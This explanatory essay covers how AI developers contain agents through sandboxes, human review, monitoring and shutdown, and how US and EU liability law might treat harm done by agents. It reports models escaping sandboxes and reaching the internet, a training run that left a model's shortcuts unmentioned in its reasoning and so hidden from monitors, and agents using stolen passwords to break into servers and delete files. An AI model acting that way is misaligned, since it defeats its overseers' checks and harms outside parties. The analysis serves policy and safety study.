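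OpenAI has since made isolation much stricter. In October, the company announced that its most advanced ("frontier") models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the wider system.

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now puts three barriers around research models. A sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the job from the physical computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. A model that gets through one barrier still faces the others. OpenAI continually tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the tests revealed escapes from hardened virtual machines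 and new paths to the internet. Finding several such gaps suggests that more may remain.

An agent isolated from the outside world can't book a flight, so OpenAI relies on isolation most during research. Once employees start using a model for real work, OpenAI shifts its focus to alignment, classifiers and monitoring, and after public release to alignment, classifiers and investigation of what has already happened. Although models have had more safety training and testing by then, OpenAI relaxes the safeguard that depends least on the model's good behavior just as the number of users grows.

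### Human approval of actions

Some agents pause before a sensitive action and ask a person to approve it. In principle, this works very well against harm that an agent initiates on its own, because the reviewer can reject a bad action without knowing where the idea came from. However, the reviewer must understand the action and have time to think about it.

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and one person reviews them all in an eight-hour shift. With no breaks, the reviewer has 14.4 seconds per action (28,800 seconds divided by 2,000). The number of harmful actions that get through depends on the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions the reviewer approves by mistake. The rates below are illustrative assumptions, and the last column assumes that misses are independent.

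| Assumed miss rate | Harmful actions approved per day | Per five-day week | Chance of a day with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 20% | 2 | 10 | 11% |
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 0.1% |

A 5 percent miss rate seems optimistic at this speed. Just finding out whose password an agent is using could take more than 14 seconds. The reviewer will also see 199 harmless actions for every harmful one, which makes approval a habit. A reviewer who supervises ten such agents has less than a second and a half per action.

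An obvious remedy is to show the reviewer only the actions that look risky. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, a tool that, according to 日本時事新聞, picks out potentially dangerous operations and sends them back to the user. If a tool like this forwards 50 of the 2,000 actions, the reviewer has more than nine minutes for each and might achieve a 5 percent miss rate. But safety then depends mostly on the tool, because no person sees the harmful actions it mistakes for routine ones. If it makes that mistake with 2 of the 10 harmful actions and the reviewer misses 5 percent of the other 8, an average of 2.4 harmful actions get through each day. That is slightly more than the 2 missed by a hurried reviewer who looks at everything and has a 20 percent miss rate.

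These figures are also based on the assumption that each action is harmful or harmless by itself. OpenAI warns that an agent working for days can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce something nobody would have approved. A reviewer who sees the steps one at a time could miss the problem even with an hour to review each one.

*Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes Desai and Riedl's suggestion that an agent should explain its plan before it acts. Reviewing one plan is much more realistic than reviewing 2,000 steps, and it would catch many misunderstandings early. It would do less about choices the agent makes later. For example, if an agent goes to fetch the March sales file, finds the folder locked, and uses a colleague's password to open it, the plan it wrote beforehand will not have mentioned the password.

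### Activity monitoring

Security teams traditionally monitor for signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. An agent doing its job from its usual account may show none of these signs. Monitoring can still work if it covers what the account does, and both Hugging Face and AISI discovered their incidents through monitoring.

OpenAI's trouble in July was partly due to limited monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had closely monitored only what it called its "highest risk workloads". In August it described a broader system with several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These check the agent's actions and any available reasoning for things like data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly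 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. 日本時事新聞 reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring all use of frontier models in research and by its own staff.

OpenAI has also started to judge whole sessions instead of single actions. It tested this by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved, and the new monitor caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI rated everything the monitor missed as low severity. However, a replay never reproduces the original situation exactly, and a test built from past failures can't reveal much about new kinds of failure.

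Much of this monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning, so it matters whether that reasoning mentions what the model is actually doing. Google discovered by accident how easily this can change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without properly doing the task) was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning.

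*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's full report showing that, over the run, words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could therefore have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start.

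The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The model need not have intended to deceive anyone, since training had simply made certain words less likely. Google offers the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. This is awkward for anyone used to managing people or ordinary software, because the natural response to a worrying line in a log is to train it away.

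### Shutdown

A shutdown switch stops a system whatever caused the problem, so it works even when no human has done wrong. But a person or program must first detect the problem and trigger the switch.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise got through a configuration flaw and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later. The agent still ran for 2.5 hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), which appeared while US lawmakers were pressing for AI "kill switches". More than two of those hours passed after the human review began. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Either this alert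 was not classed as top-priority, or the rule did not work.

OpenAI has since described a central system that can halt any job running a model on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* says output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops if the halting system itself fails. The system acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if the researcher who wrote a program never included a stop function. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay comes from the way the system temporarily stores permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it further.

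An agent that takes 2,000 actions over 24 hours takes one about every 43 seconds. A 35-second halt would allow roughly one more action, compared with about 208 in 2.5 hours. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the agent, and in September that decision took the longest. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet. This may be the more important change, because it removes the human decision in one clearly defined emergency. An automatic rule would be harder to apply to an agent that is misusing its authorized access, because the rule would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

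Stopping an agent doesn't recover the data it has copied, and the company still has to decide when to start again. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the method of rewarding successful results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls that standard "aspirational" for now.

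## How the law treats ordinary software, and whether AI is a product

When a safeguard fails, the person or company that suffers the loss may sue to recover it. One obvious option is product liability law, which lets victims sue the maker of a defective product. This liability is often strict, meaning the maker must pay even if it took reasonable care. But makers of ordinary software have seldom paid for the harm their programs do, for reasons that long predate AI agents.

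### Why software makers have seldom paid

Most programs come with a license in which the maker disclaims responsibility for faults and limits what it will pay, often to the price of the software. US courts generally enforce these terms between businesses. In *M. A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company blamed a bug in Timberline's bid-preparation program for a bid that was $1.95 million too low. Washington State's highest court upheld a clause that limited the company's recovery to what it had paid for the license.

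A license binds only those who accept it, so if an agent breaks into a stranger's servers, the stranger can ignore the disclaimer. But the economic loss rule generally prevents victims from recovering purely financial loss in tort, meaning lost money without any injury or property damage. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood. Software failures mostly cause purely financial loss, such as missed orders and wasted staff time.

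Lawyers have also argued for decades over whether software is a product. Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes about technology and product liability, says that US courts traditionally treated it as a service, which often ruled out strict liability. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that the Restatement, an influential summary of US law, excludes services from its definition of products, though according to its notes, many commentators wanted software included.

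The dispute is partly about whether information can be a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers of a mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. The court also suggested in passing that software might be a product, like the charts.

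### Does AI differ enough from other software?

People who argue for treating AI differently usually start by pointing out that a model's behavior comes from training rather than written rules. The UIC Law Library notes that even a system's creators cannot easily interpret its decisions or fully predict its results. An AI system also has many more uses than a simple product such as a toaster, so its developer has trouble listing the ways it could hurt someone. And an agent takes actions such as logging in, buying and deleting, while older programs mostly gave information to a person who then decided what to do.

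Supporters of new liability rules see AI's unpredictability as a reason for developers to pay, but Google has used something close to it as a defense. The company argued in May that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

Skeptics reply that these are all differences of degree. Nobody can fully predict a large conventional program, which is why programs have bugs. Operating systems and spreadsheets have countless uses. Conventional software has also acted without human approval for years. In 2012, a faulty trading program at the firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in under an hour. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Senator Josh Hawley makes this argument by comparing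 AI to a toy car. He says parents can sue the maker if a defective toy car injures a child, and asks, "Why should AI be treated any differently?"

The skeptics seem right about most of a product claim. A court need not consider how software came to behave as it did when deciding whether it is a product or which losses to compensate. The skeptics' argument is weaker when a victim has to prove a defect. Investigators traced Knight's losses to old code that the firm had left on one server, but no such code explains an agent's use of a colleague's password.

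### The steps of a product claim

A claimant generally has to prove that the item is a product, that it was defective when it left the maker's hands, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

The first step usually also requires a sale or other commercial distribution. That would be a problem for a product claim over the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

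For the second step, the Restatement recognizes three kinds of defect:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of thousands. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A **design defect** is a flaw in the plan itself, so every unit has it. An example is a car with its fuel tank where a rear collision will crush it.
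- A **warning defect** is a lack of instructions or warnings that would have made the product reasonably safe.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defect, and that the link is close enough for a court to hold the maker responsible. In a misuse case, the maker can blame the criminal who used its product. When an AI agent chose the harmful act itself, there is no criminal to blame, and a court is likely to treat the agent's choice as part of how the product worked. This makes causation easier to prove than in a misuse case.

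The claim may still be difficult to prove. An agent can respond differently to the same task each time, so a successful rerun proves little. The claimant must also show that a better design would have prevented this particular act, and that proof may depend on logs that only the developer or deployer holds.

At the fourth step, courts readily compensate injury and damage to physical property. If the loss is purely financial, the economic loss rule applies again, whether an AI agent or a payroll program caused it.

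### What is a defect when the system works as trained?

If an agent breaks into a server, as its training made it likely to do, a claimant might call this a manufacturing defect, arguing that the developer intended a law-abiding agent and produced something else. This would help the claimant because the developer's care would be irrelevant. But every copy of the model has the same weights, so there is no flawed copy to compare with sound ones. A court would have to treat the developer's written aims for the model as its "intended design", which would extend the category well beyond its usual scope.

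A design claim fits better. The maker can't defeat such a claim by showing that the product works as designed, because the complaint is about the design itself. For an AI agent, the design would reasonably include the training process, the surrounding software and the default permissions.

Many US courts judge designs by a risk-utility test, which compares a design's dangers with its benefits and with the cost of making it safer. The claimant often has to identify a reasonable alternative design. (California is friendlier to claimants. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.)

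To see how the test might work, suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing for its agents. Better monitoring would add 20 percent, roughly the overhead OpenAI reported for its own system, so the safer design would cost $20 million more. Suppose also that unmonitored agents would do $30 million of damage to outsiders each year. If monitoring prevented 90 percent of that damage, it would save $27 million, and leaving it out would look unreasonable. If it prevented half, it would save only $15 million, and the developer would have a decent defense. Courts rarely calculate this precisely, and the $30 million would be especially hard to estimate for a new kind of agent because there would be few past incidents.

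Evidence of a workable alternative may be easier to find. A claimant's lawyer could cite OpenAI's finding, after the July attack, that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software made its models far less likely to compromise outside systems. A developer might answer that an agent restrained in this way is less useful, because the persistence that leads it to a stolen password also helps it get past ordinary software faults. The claimant would then need to show that the safer agent still does its job.

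The main alternative to the risk-utility test is the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, rely on this idea, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test suits at least the clearer cases involving AI agents, because few people who ask an agent for a sales report expect it to hack another company. It gives less guidance on questions where ordinary people have no settled expectations, such as how an agent should handle ambiguous permissions.

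A failure-to-warn claim would do little to help a stranger. The owner of the breached server never saw the agent's instructions, and a general notice that agents may act unexpectedly would not have protected anyone. But a specific warning, for instance that the agent searches for passwords when it finds a locked folder, might have led the deployer to tighten permissions.

### How US courts have ruled

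The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. The company argued that strict product liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that on May 21, 2025, a federal court in Florida rejected the company's motion to dismiss.

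The court treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained of design choices such as the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters with human mannerisms. The court also allowed a claim to proceed that Google was liable as the maker of a component part. It declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

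The court was ruling on whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Character.AI then settled (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*), so no jury tested the allegations. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* takes the decision as a sign that existing law is flexible enough for AI. But *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this one may "offer false hope" to plaintiffs.

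Courts elsewhere have not all taken the same approach. In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. But the court would not extend the state's product liability doctrine to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

California will probably also produce the next important rulings on AI. In February 2026, a judge there coordinated a group of suits, including *Raine*, over psychological harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT. The National Law Review counted twelve suits in the group, and lawyers expected four more from October to join. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the court in *Raine* had not yet decided duty, defect or causation, and that courts in general had not adopted a broad theory of when AI is defective.

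These cases are about what chatbots said to people. A victim of an agent's actions may find it easier to show that the AI is a product, because an agent that logs in to a server with a stolen password has not conveyed an idea to the server's owner. The distinction in *Garcia* between the app and its expressions would then matter much less. No court has yet decided this question.

Agents have nonetheless begun to appear in lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, but they also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

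### What the AI LEAD Act would change

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025), which would define AI systems as products nationwide and let victims sue in federal court. Victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defective condition even if it had taken "all possible care".

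Under the bill, a claimant alleging defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from an incident of a kind that ordinarily results from one. Lanphear doubts that this inference, which works for exploding bottles, transfers well to AI, because it is hard to say what "ordinarily" happens with a system whose results depend on its training, safeguards, setting and prompt. She also asks what would count as a "defective condition" in software, since the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

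The bill would reduce two of the old obstacles. It would bar enforcement of license terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm under the bill, and, as Lanphear explains, "harm" would include financial injury as well as personal injury and property damage.

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to stand in for a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Insolvency is a real possibility in this industry. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). But if the developer was solvent, a deployer that gave an agent far too much access would usually escape liability, because carelessly choosing permissions is neither a modification nor intentional misuse. That seems a significant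 omission, because permissions strongly affect what an agent can do.

As of June 2026, BillTrack50 listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. Hawley has since joined Senator Chris Murphy in a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents, which Graham (2026) describes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

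### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product however the customer gets it, including over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and pure information such as the contents of an e-book.

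According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A model on sale before then stays under the 1985 rules, unless an update or the system's continued learning changes it so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

The European Union directive's test for a defect resembles the consumer-expectations test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to propose a better design, and the maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in a warning. The directive's preamble, which guides courts but creates no rules, comes close to addressing self-directed harm. According to the preamble, a maker whose design lets a product develop "unexpected behaviour"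 should be liable if someone is hurt as a result. A European court is therefore unlikely to be persuaded that an agent merely worked as trained.

Suppose a family tells a household agent to cut its heating bill, and the agent switches off the boiler during a freeze, putting an elderly resident in the hospital. The developer might argue that the agent was safe when the family bought it and changed later. Under the directive, that defense fails if the defect came from software within the developer's control, including updates or machine learning. The developer has control for as long as it can supply updates.

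The resident would also get help with evidence. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. If the developer instead hands over records that no outsider can understand, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that she faces excessive difficulty in proving them and shows that they are likely. She doesn't have to explain the model's inner workings. The developer can still rebut either presumption.

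One defense could matter a good deal for new kinds of AI. A developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. After the public reports of 2026, a developer could hardly argue that nobody knew agents work around restrictions, though it might still claim that a particular failure was undiscoverable. EU countries may remove this defense for specific types of product.

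The directive is much narrower in the losses it covers. It provides compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss or invasions of privacy. A freelance photographer who uses one laptop for work and family could claim for damage to the laptop but not for the loss of clients' photos stored on it.

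### A business whose servers an agent has breached

Imagine a marketing firm buys an AI agent and asks it to collect prices from public websites. One website, owned by a company that sells machine parts, blocks the agent, so the agent finds a leaked password and uses it to enter the company's servers. There it deletes some files, including family photos that a customer had stored in a personal account. Neither the marketing firm nor the agent's developer wanted any of this.

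The parts company accepted no license, so no disclaimer bars its claim. In the United States, it could argue that the agent is a product and that a safer design would have kept it out of other people's servers. It would have a reasonable case that the agent was defective, and no human criminal's actions would complicate causation. But its claim would be harder to win because its losses are almost entirely financial.

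| Loss | US product law today | AI LEAD Act as introduced | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 for investigators and rebuilding servers | Doubtful without physical damage | Counts as harm, but the company may be unable to sue | Excluded |
| $200,000 in lost sales | Generally excluded on its own | Counts as harm, but the company may be unable to sue | Excluded |
| $50,000 to re-create deleted order records | Unsettled, because courts disagree on whether data is property | Counts as harm, but the company may be unable to sue | Excluded |
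| The customer's deleted family photos | Unsettled for the same reason | The customer may sue | Covered, unless the customer can restore them for free |

The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, is inconsistent about whether companies can sue. Its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant is wide enough to include companies, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. This may be a drafting error. Read literally, though, the bill would not let the parts company sue under it, and the company would have to rely on an attorney general to bring a case.

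In the EU, the parts company could not sue the developer under the directive for its $400,000 in losses, because only natural persons, meaning human beings, have a right to compensation. The customer who lost photos could sue. The marketing firm would probably owe nothing under the directive because it only used the agent. However, a firm that builds its own agent around someone else's model can count as a manufacturer.

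So a breached business has good reason to look beyond product liability, as the first suit over the Hugging Face breach did. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group and not the victim, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. The group sought an order against further intrusions and no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". In Europe, the directive leaves national fault rules in place, so the parts company could still try to recover its losses by proving that the developer or the marketing firm was careless.

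## Negligence when the system made the harmful choice

The parts company could also sue the marketing firm or the agent's developer for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A negligence claim doesn't require a product, a sale or a defect, but it does require that a person or company was careless. That is hard to show here because nobody at either firm told the agent to use a leaked password. Yao (2026) writes in *Acting with AI* that the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it.

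### Whose carelessness counts

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five elements of negligence that US state courts recognize: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. A standard California jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), has a shorter list: the claimant must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing it.

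Duty should cause the least trouble in most states. Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. An AI agent can't owe a duty because it is not a legal person, but the companies that trained it, set its permissions and gave it work owe duties of their own. (This general duty covers injury and property damage, and the economic loss rule applies here too.)

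Of the elements of negligence, breach depends most on a human decision. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) defines negligence as doing something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or failing to do something that such a person would. A jury would therefore consider what people did before the agent used the password, not whether the agent acted reasonably in using it. It might look at the developer's decision to release the agent without testing how it responds to a blocked website, or the marketing firm's decision to let it run unsupervised all weekend.

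Abungu repeats an example about two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk. Likewise, two firms that run the same agent with the same careless settings are equally negligent, even if only one firm's agent breaks into a server. If everyone responsible for an agent took reasonable care, nobody has breached a duty, even if the agent does something outrageous.

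To prove factual causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had been careful. An agent's persistence can make this harder. If the parts company argues that the marketing firm should have blocked the agent from login pages, the firm might answer that the agent would have found another way in. If true, that answer could defeat the company's argument, even though it reflects badly on the firm for leaving such an agent unsupervised.

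Proximate causation concerns whether the carelessness and the harm are closely enough connected to justify liability. A defendant is most likely to point to the agent's own choice when contesting this element.

### When a later act breaks the chain

A careless defendant usually can't escape liability by pointing to another cause. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* rules out that excuse when "some other person, condition, or event" was also a substantial factor. In *Scott v. Shepherd*, an English case from 1773, a man threw a lit firework into a market. Two people in turn threw it away from themselves, and it put out a third person's eye. The court held the first man liable. Abungu finds an early form of the modern rule in the dissent of Justice Blackstone, who suggested that a later act need not break the chain of causation if the injury was a predictable result of the original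 wrong.

Some later acts break the chain of causation, and lawyers call these superseding causes. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to prove, among other things, that a third party acted later, that a reasonable person would consider the act "highly unusual or an extraordinary response", and that the defendant had no reason to expect it. A separate instruction, *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), covers intentional and criminal acts.

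Suppose a kitchen shop forgets to lock its back door, and a thief takes a knife and stabs someone in the next town. The shop was careless, and the thief would not have had that knife if the door had been locked. But a court may hold only the thief responsible, because the stabbing was deliberate and the shop had no reason to plan for it. The result could be different for a gun shop that had already had three break-ins, because preventing theft by violent people is a large part of why a gun shop should lock its door.

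A defendant could argue that an AI agent's wholly unexpected decision was a superseding cause. The jury instructions refer to a third party, which suggests a person, but Alexi's *What is the test for a superseding cause?* quotes a 2014 California appeal decision that defines the term as an act of "a third party or other force". The defendant could compare the agent's decision to a freak storm, which can be such a force.

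This seems a weak argument for the company that built or ran the agent. A thief or a storm comes from outside, whereas the developer designed the agent to choose its own steps and the marketing firm bought it for that reason. When a thief breaks the chain of causation, the victim can also at least sue the thief. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter urging California's governor to approve new legislation, notes that an AI has no insurance or bank account, and compares the defendant to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog.

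Some scholars find the defense more persuasive. Abungu summarizes work by Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, who argue that an AI's unforeseeable actions often break the link between a human error and the victim's harm. But their argument depends on the actions being unforeseeable, and autonomous actions can be foreseeable. For example, a dog acts autonomously, but its owner may know that it bites.

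### The defense that California has barred

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, settled part of this question when it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies when a plaintiff sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the ...".

The wording covers developers, deployers and users, but it seems not to cover a defendant who had nothing to do with the AI. Suppose a payroll company carelessly publishes a client's password, and another firm's agent finds and uses it. The payroll company did not develop, modify or use the agent, so if the client sues, the company could still argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation.

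The statute still lets a defendant present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Comparative fault means the jury divides responsibility by percentage. If a court allowed the parts company to claim its $400,000 and the jury found the company 20 percent at fault for leaving a password exposed, it would recover at most $320,000.

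The marketing firm might try several arguments in a California court:

| The marketing firm's argument | Likely treatment under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent broke in on its own, so the firm is not responsible | Barred |
| No careful firm would have expected a price-collecting agent to look for passwords | Allowed as evidence on foreseeability |
| A disk failure had already destroyed the files a day earlier | Allowed as evidence on causation |
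| The developer knew about this behavior and did not warn customers | Allowed as evidence of comparative fault |
| The agent itself deserves 60 percent of the blame | Probably barred, because an agent is not a person or entity that can be at fault |

### Supporters, opponents and a missing problem

It is unclear how much the barred defense ever threatened claimants. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2025 analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, states that no defendant was known to have used it successfully. Its example of an attempt comes from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

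Supporters wanted to rule out the argument before companies could develop it. The Organization for Social Media Safety, a co-sponsor, told the committee that consumers could not wait decades for courts to settle the matter. The Children's Advocacy Institute, another co-sponsor, predicted less litigation because a rich company would have one fewer undecided question to appeal and one fewer reason to delay settling.

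The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of the bill, though not its basic aim. They worried that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every element and that defendants could still rebut their evidence. Senators nevertheless amended the bill, and the final version protects those three kinds of evidence. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, the amendments ended the opposition and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

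Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote AB 316, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which also supported the bill, told the committee that it was a small step and would not make any claimant's case easier to prove. The Initiative's description seems more accurate, because AB 316 removes one defense but creates no new claim and leaves the burden of proof unchanged.

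### "We could not have foreseen this"

Under California's AB 316, a defendant can no longer use "the agent decided to do it" as a defense, but can still argue that no careful company would have expected an agent to do it. This argument can bring back much of the barred defense, because a lawyer could support both with nearly the same evidence about how strange the agent's decision was. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads AB 316 as rejecting the idea that autonomy by itself breaks the chain of causation, but notes that the foreseeability defense remains.

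The remaining version of the argument is harder to win because the company has to address what it knew and what it should have known. The system's autonomy alone doesn't establish either, and a claimant can respond with the company's own test results and incident reports.

Companies also sometimes confuse not knowing why a system made a harmful choice with not knowing that it tends to make such choices. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that AI developers often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. That may be true, but a developer who cannot explain afterward why an agent searched for a password in a particular case may still know that its agents search for passwords when something blocks them.

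Much then depends on how specifically the parties describe the event. The parts company will say that an agent got around an access restriction, which sounds quite predictable. The marketing firm will say that an agent collecting prices for machine parts found one leaked password, entered one server and deleted a stranger's family photos, which nobody could have predicted. Abungu expects this dispute in most cases about AI agents. Existing law is fairly favorable to claimants on breach, since most state courts don't require the exact injury to have been foreseeable. On proximate causation, a Connecticut court asked in 1983 whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". But claimants can still lose if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unexpected.

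The state where the claimant sues also matters. Judges decide whether the defendant owed a duty, but in Arizona and Wisconsin they no longer consider foreseeability when doing so and leave it to juries at the later stages. New York courts look closely at the particular facts before recognizing a duty, so a judge there could dismiss a claim over a novel AI failure before a jury heard it.

Abungu instead wants judges in such states to hold that a developer always owes a duty to people who suffer personal injury from the misuse, misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of its autonomous agent. In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The family could reach a jury without proving that anyone could have predicted this particular scheduling error, but they would still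 have to prove carelessness and causation.

Abungu justifies the proposal by arguing that developers chose unpredictability. They could have used simpler, more transparent methods such as decision trees, but they preferred accuracy and commercial value, so they should not be able to use the resulting opacity to avoid liability. The reply that nobody can build a capable agent out of decision trees seems right, but it only partly answers the argument, because developers could still choose whether to build an agent at all. The proposal would not help the parts company, however, because Abungu limits it to personal injury.

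### The cost of care and the loss that remains

Once harm is foreseeable, the next question is how much a company should have spent to prevent it. The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with no attendant aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. If a precaution would reduce the risk without removing it, its cost should be compared with the reduction in expected loss.

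Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 million loss in a year, and stricter isolation costing $2 million would reduce that chance to 0.2 percent.

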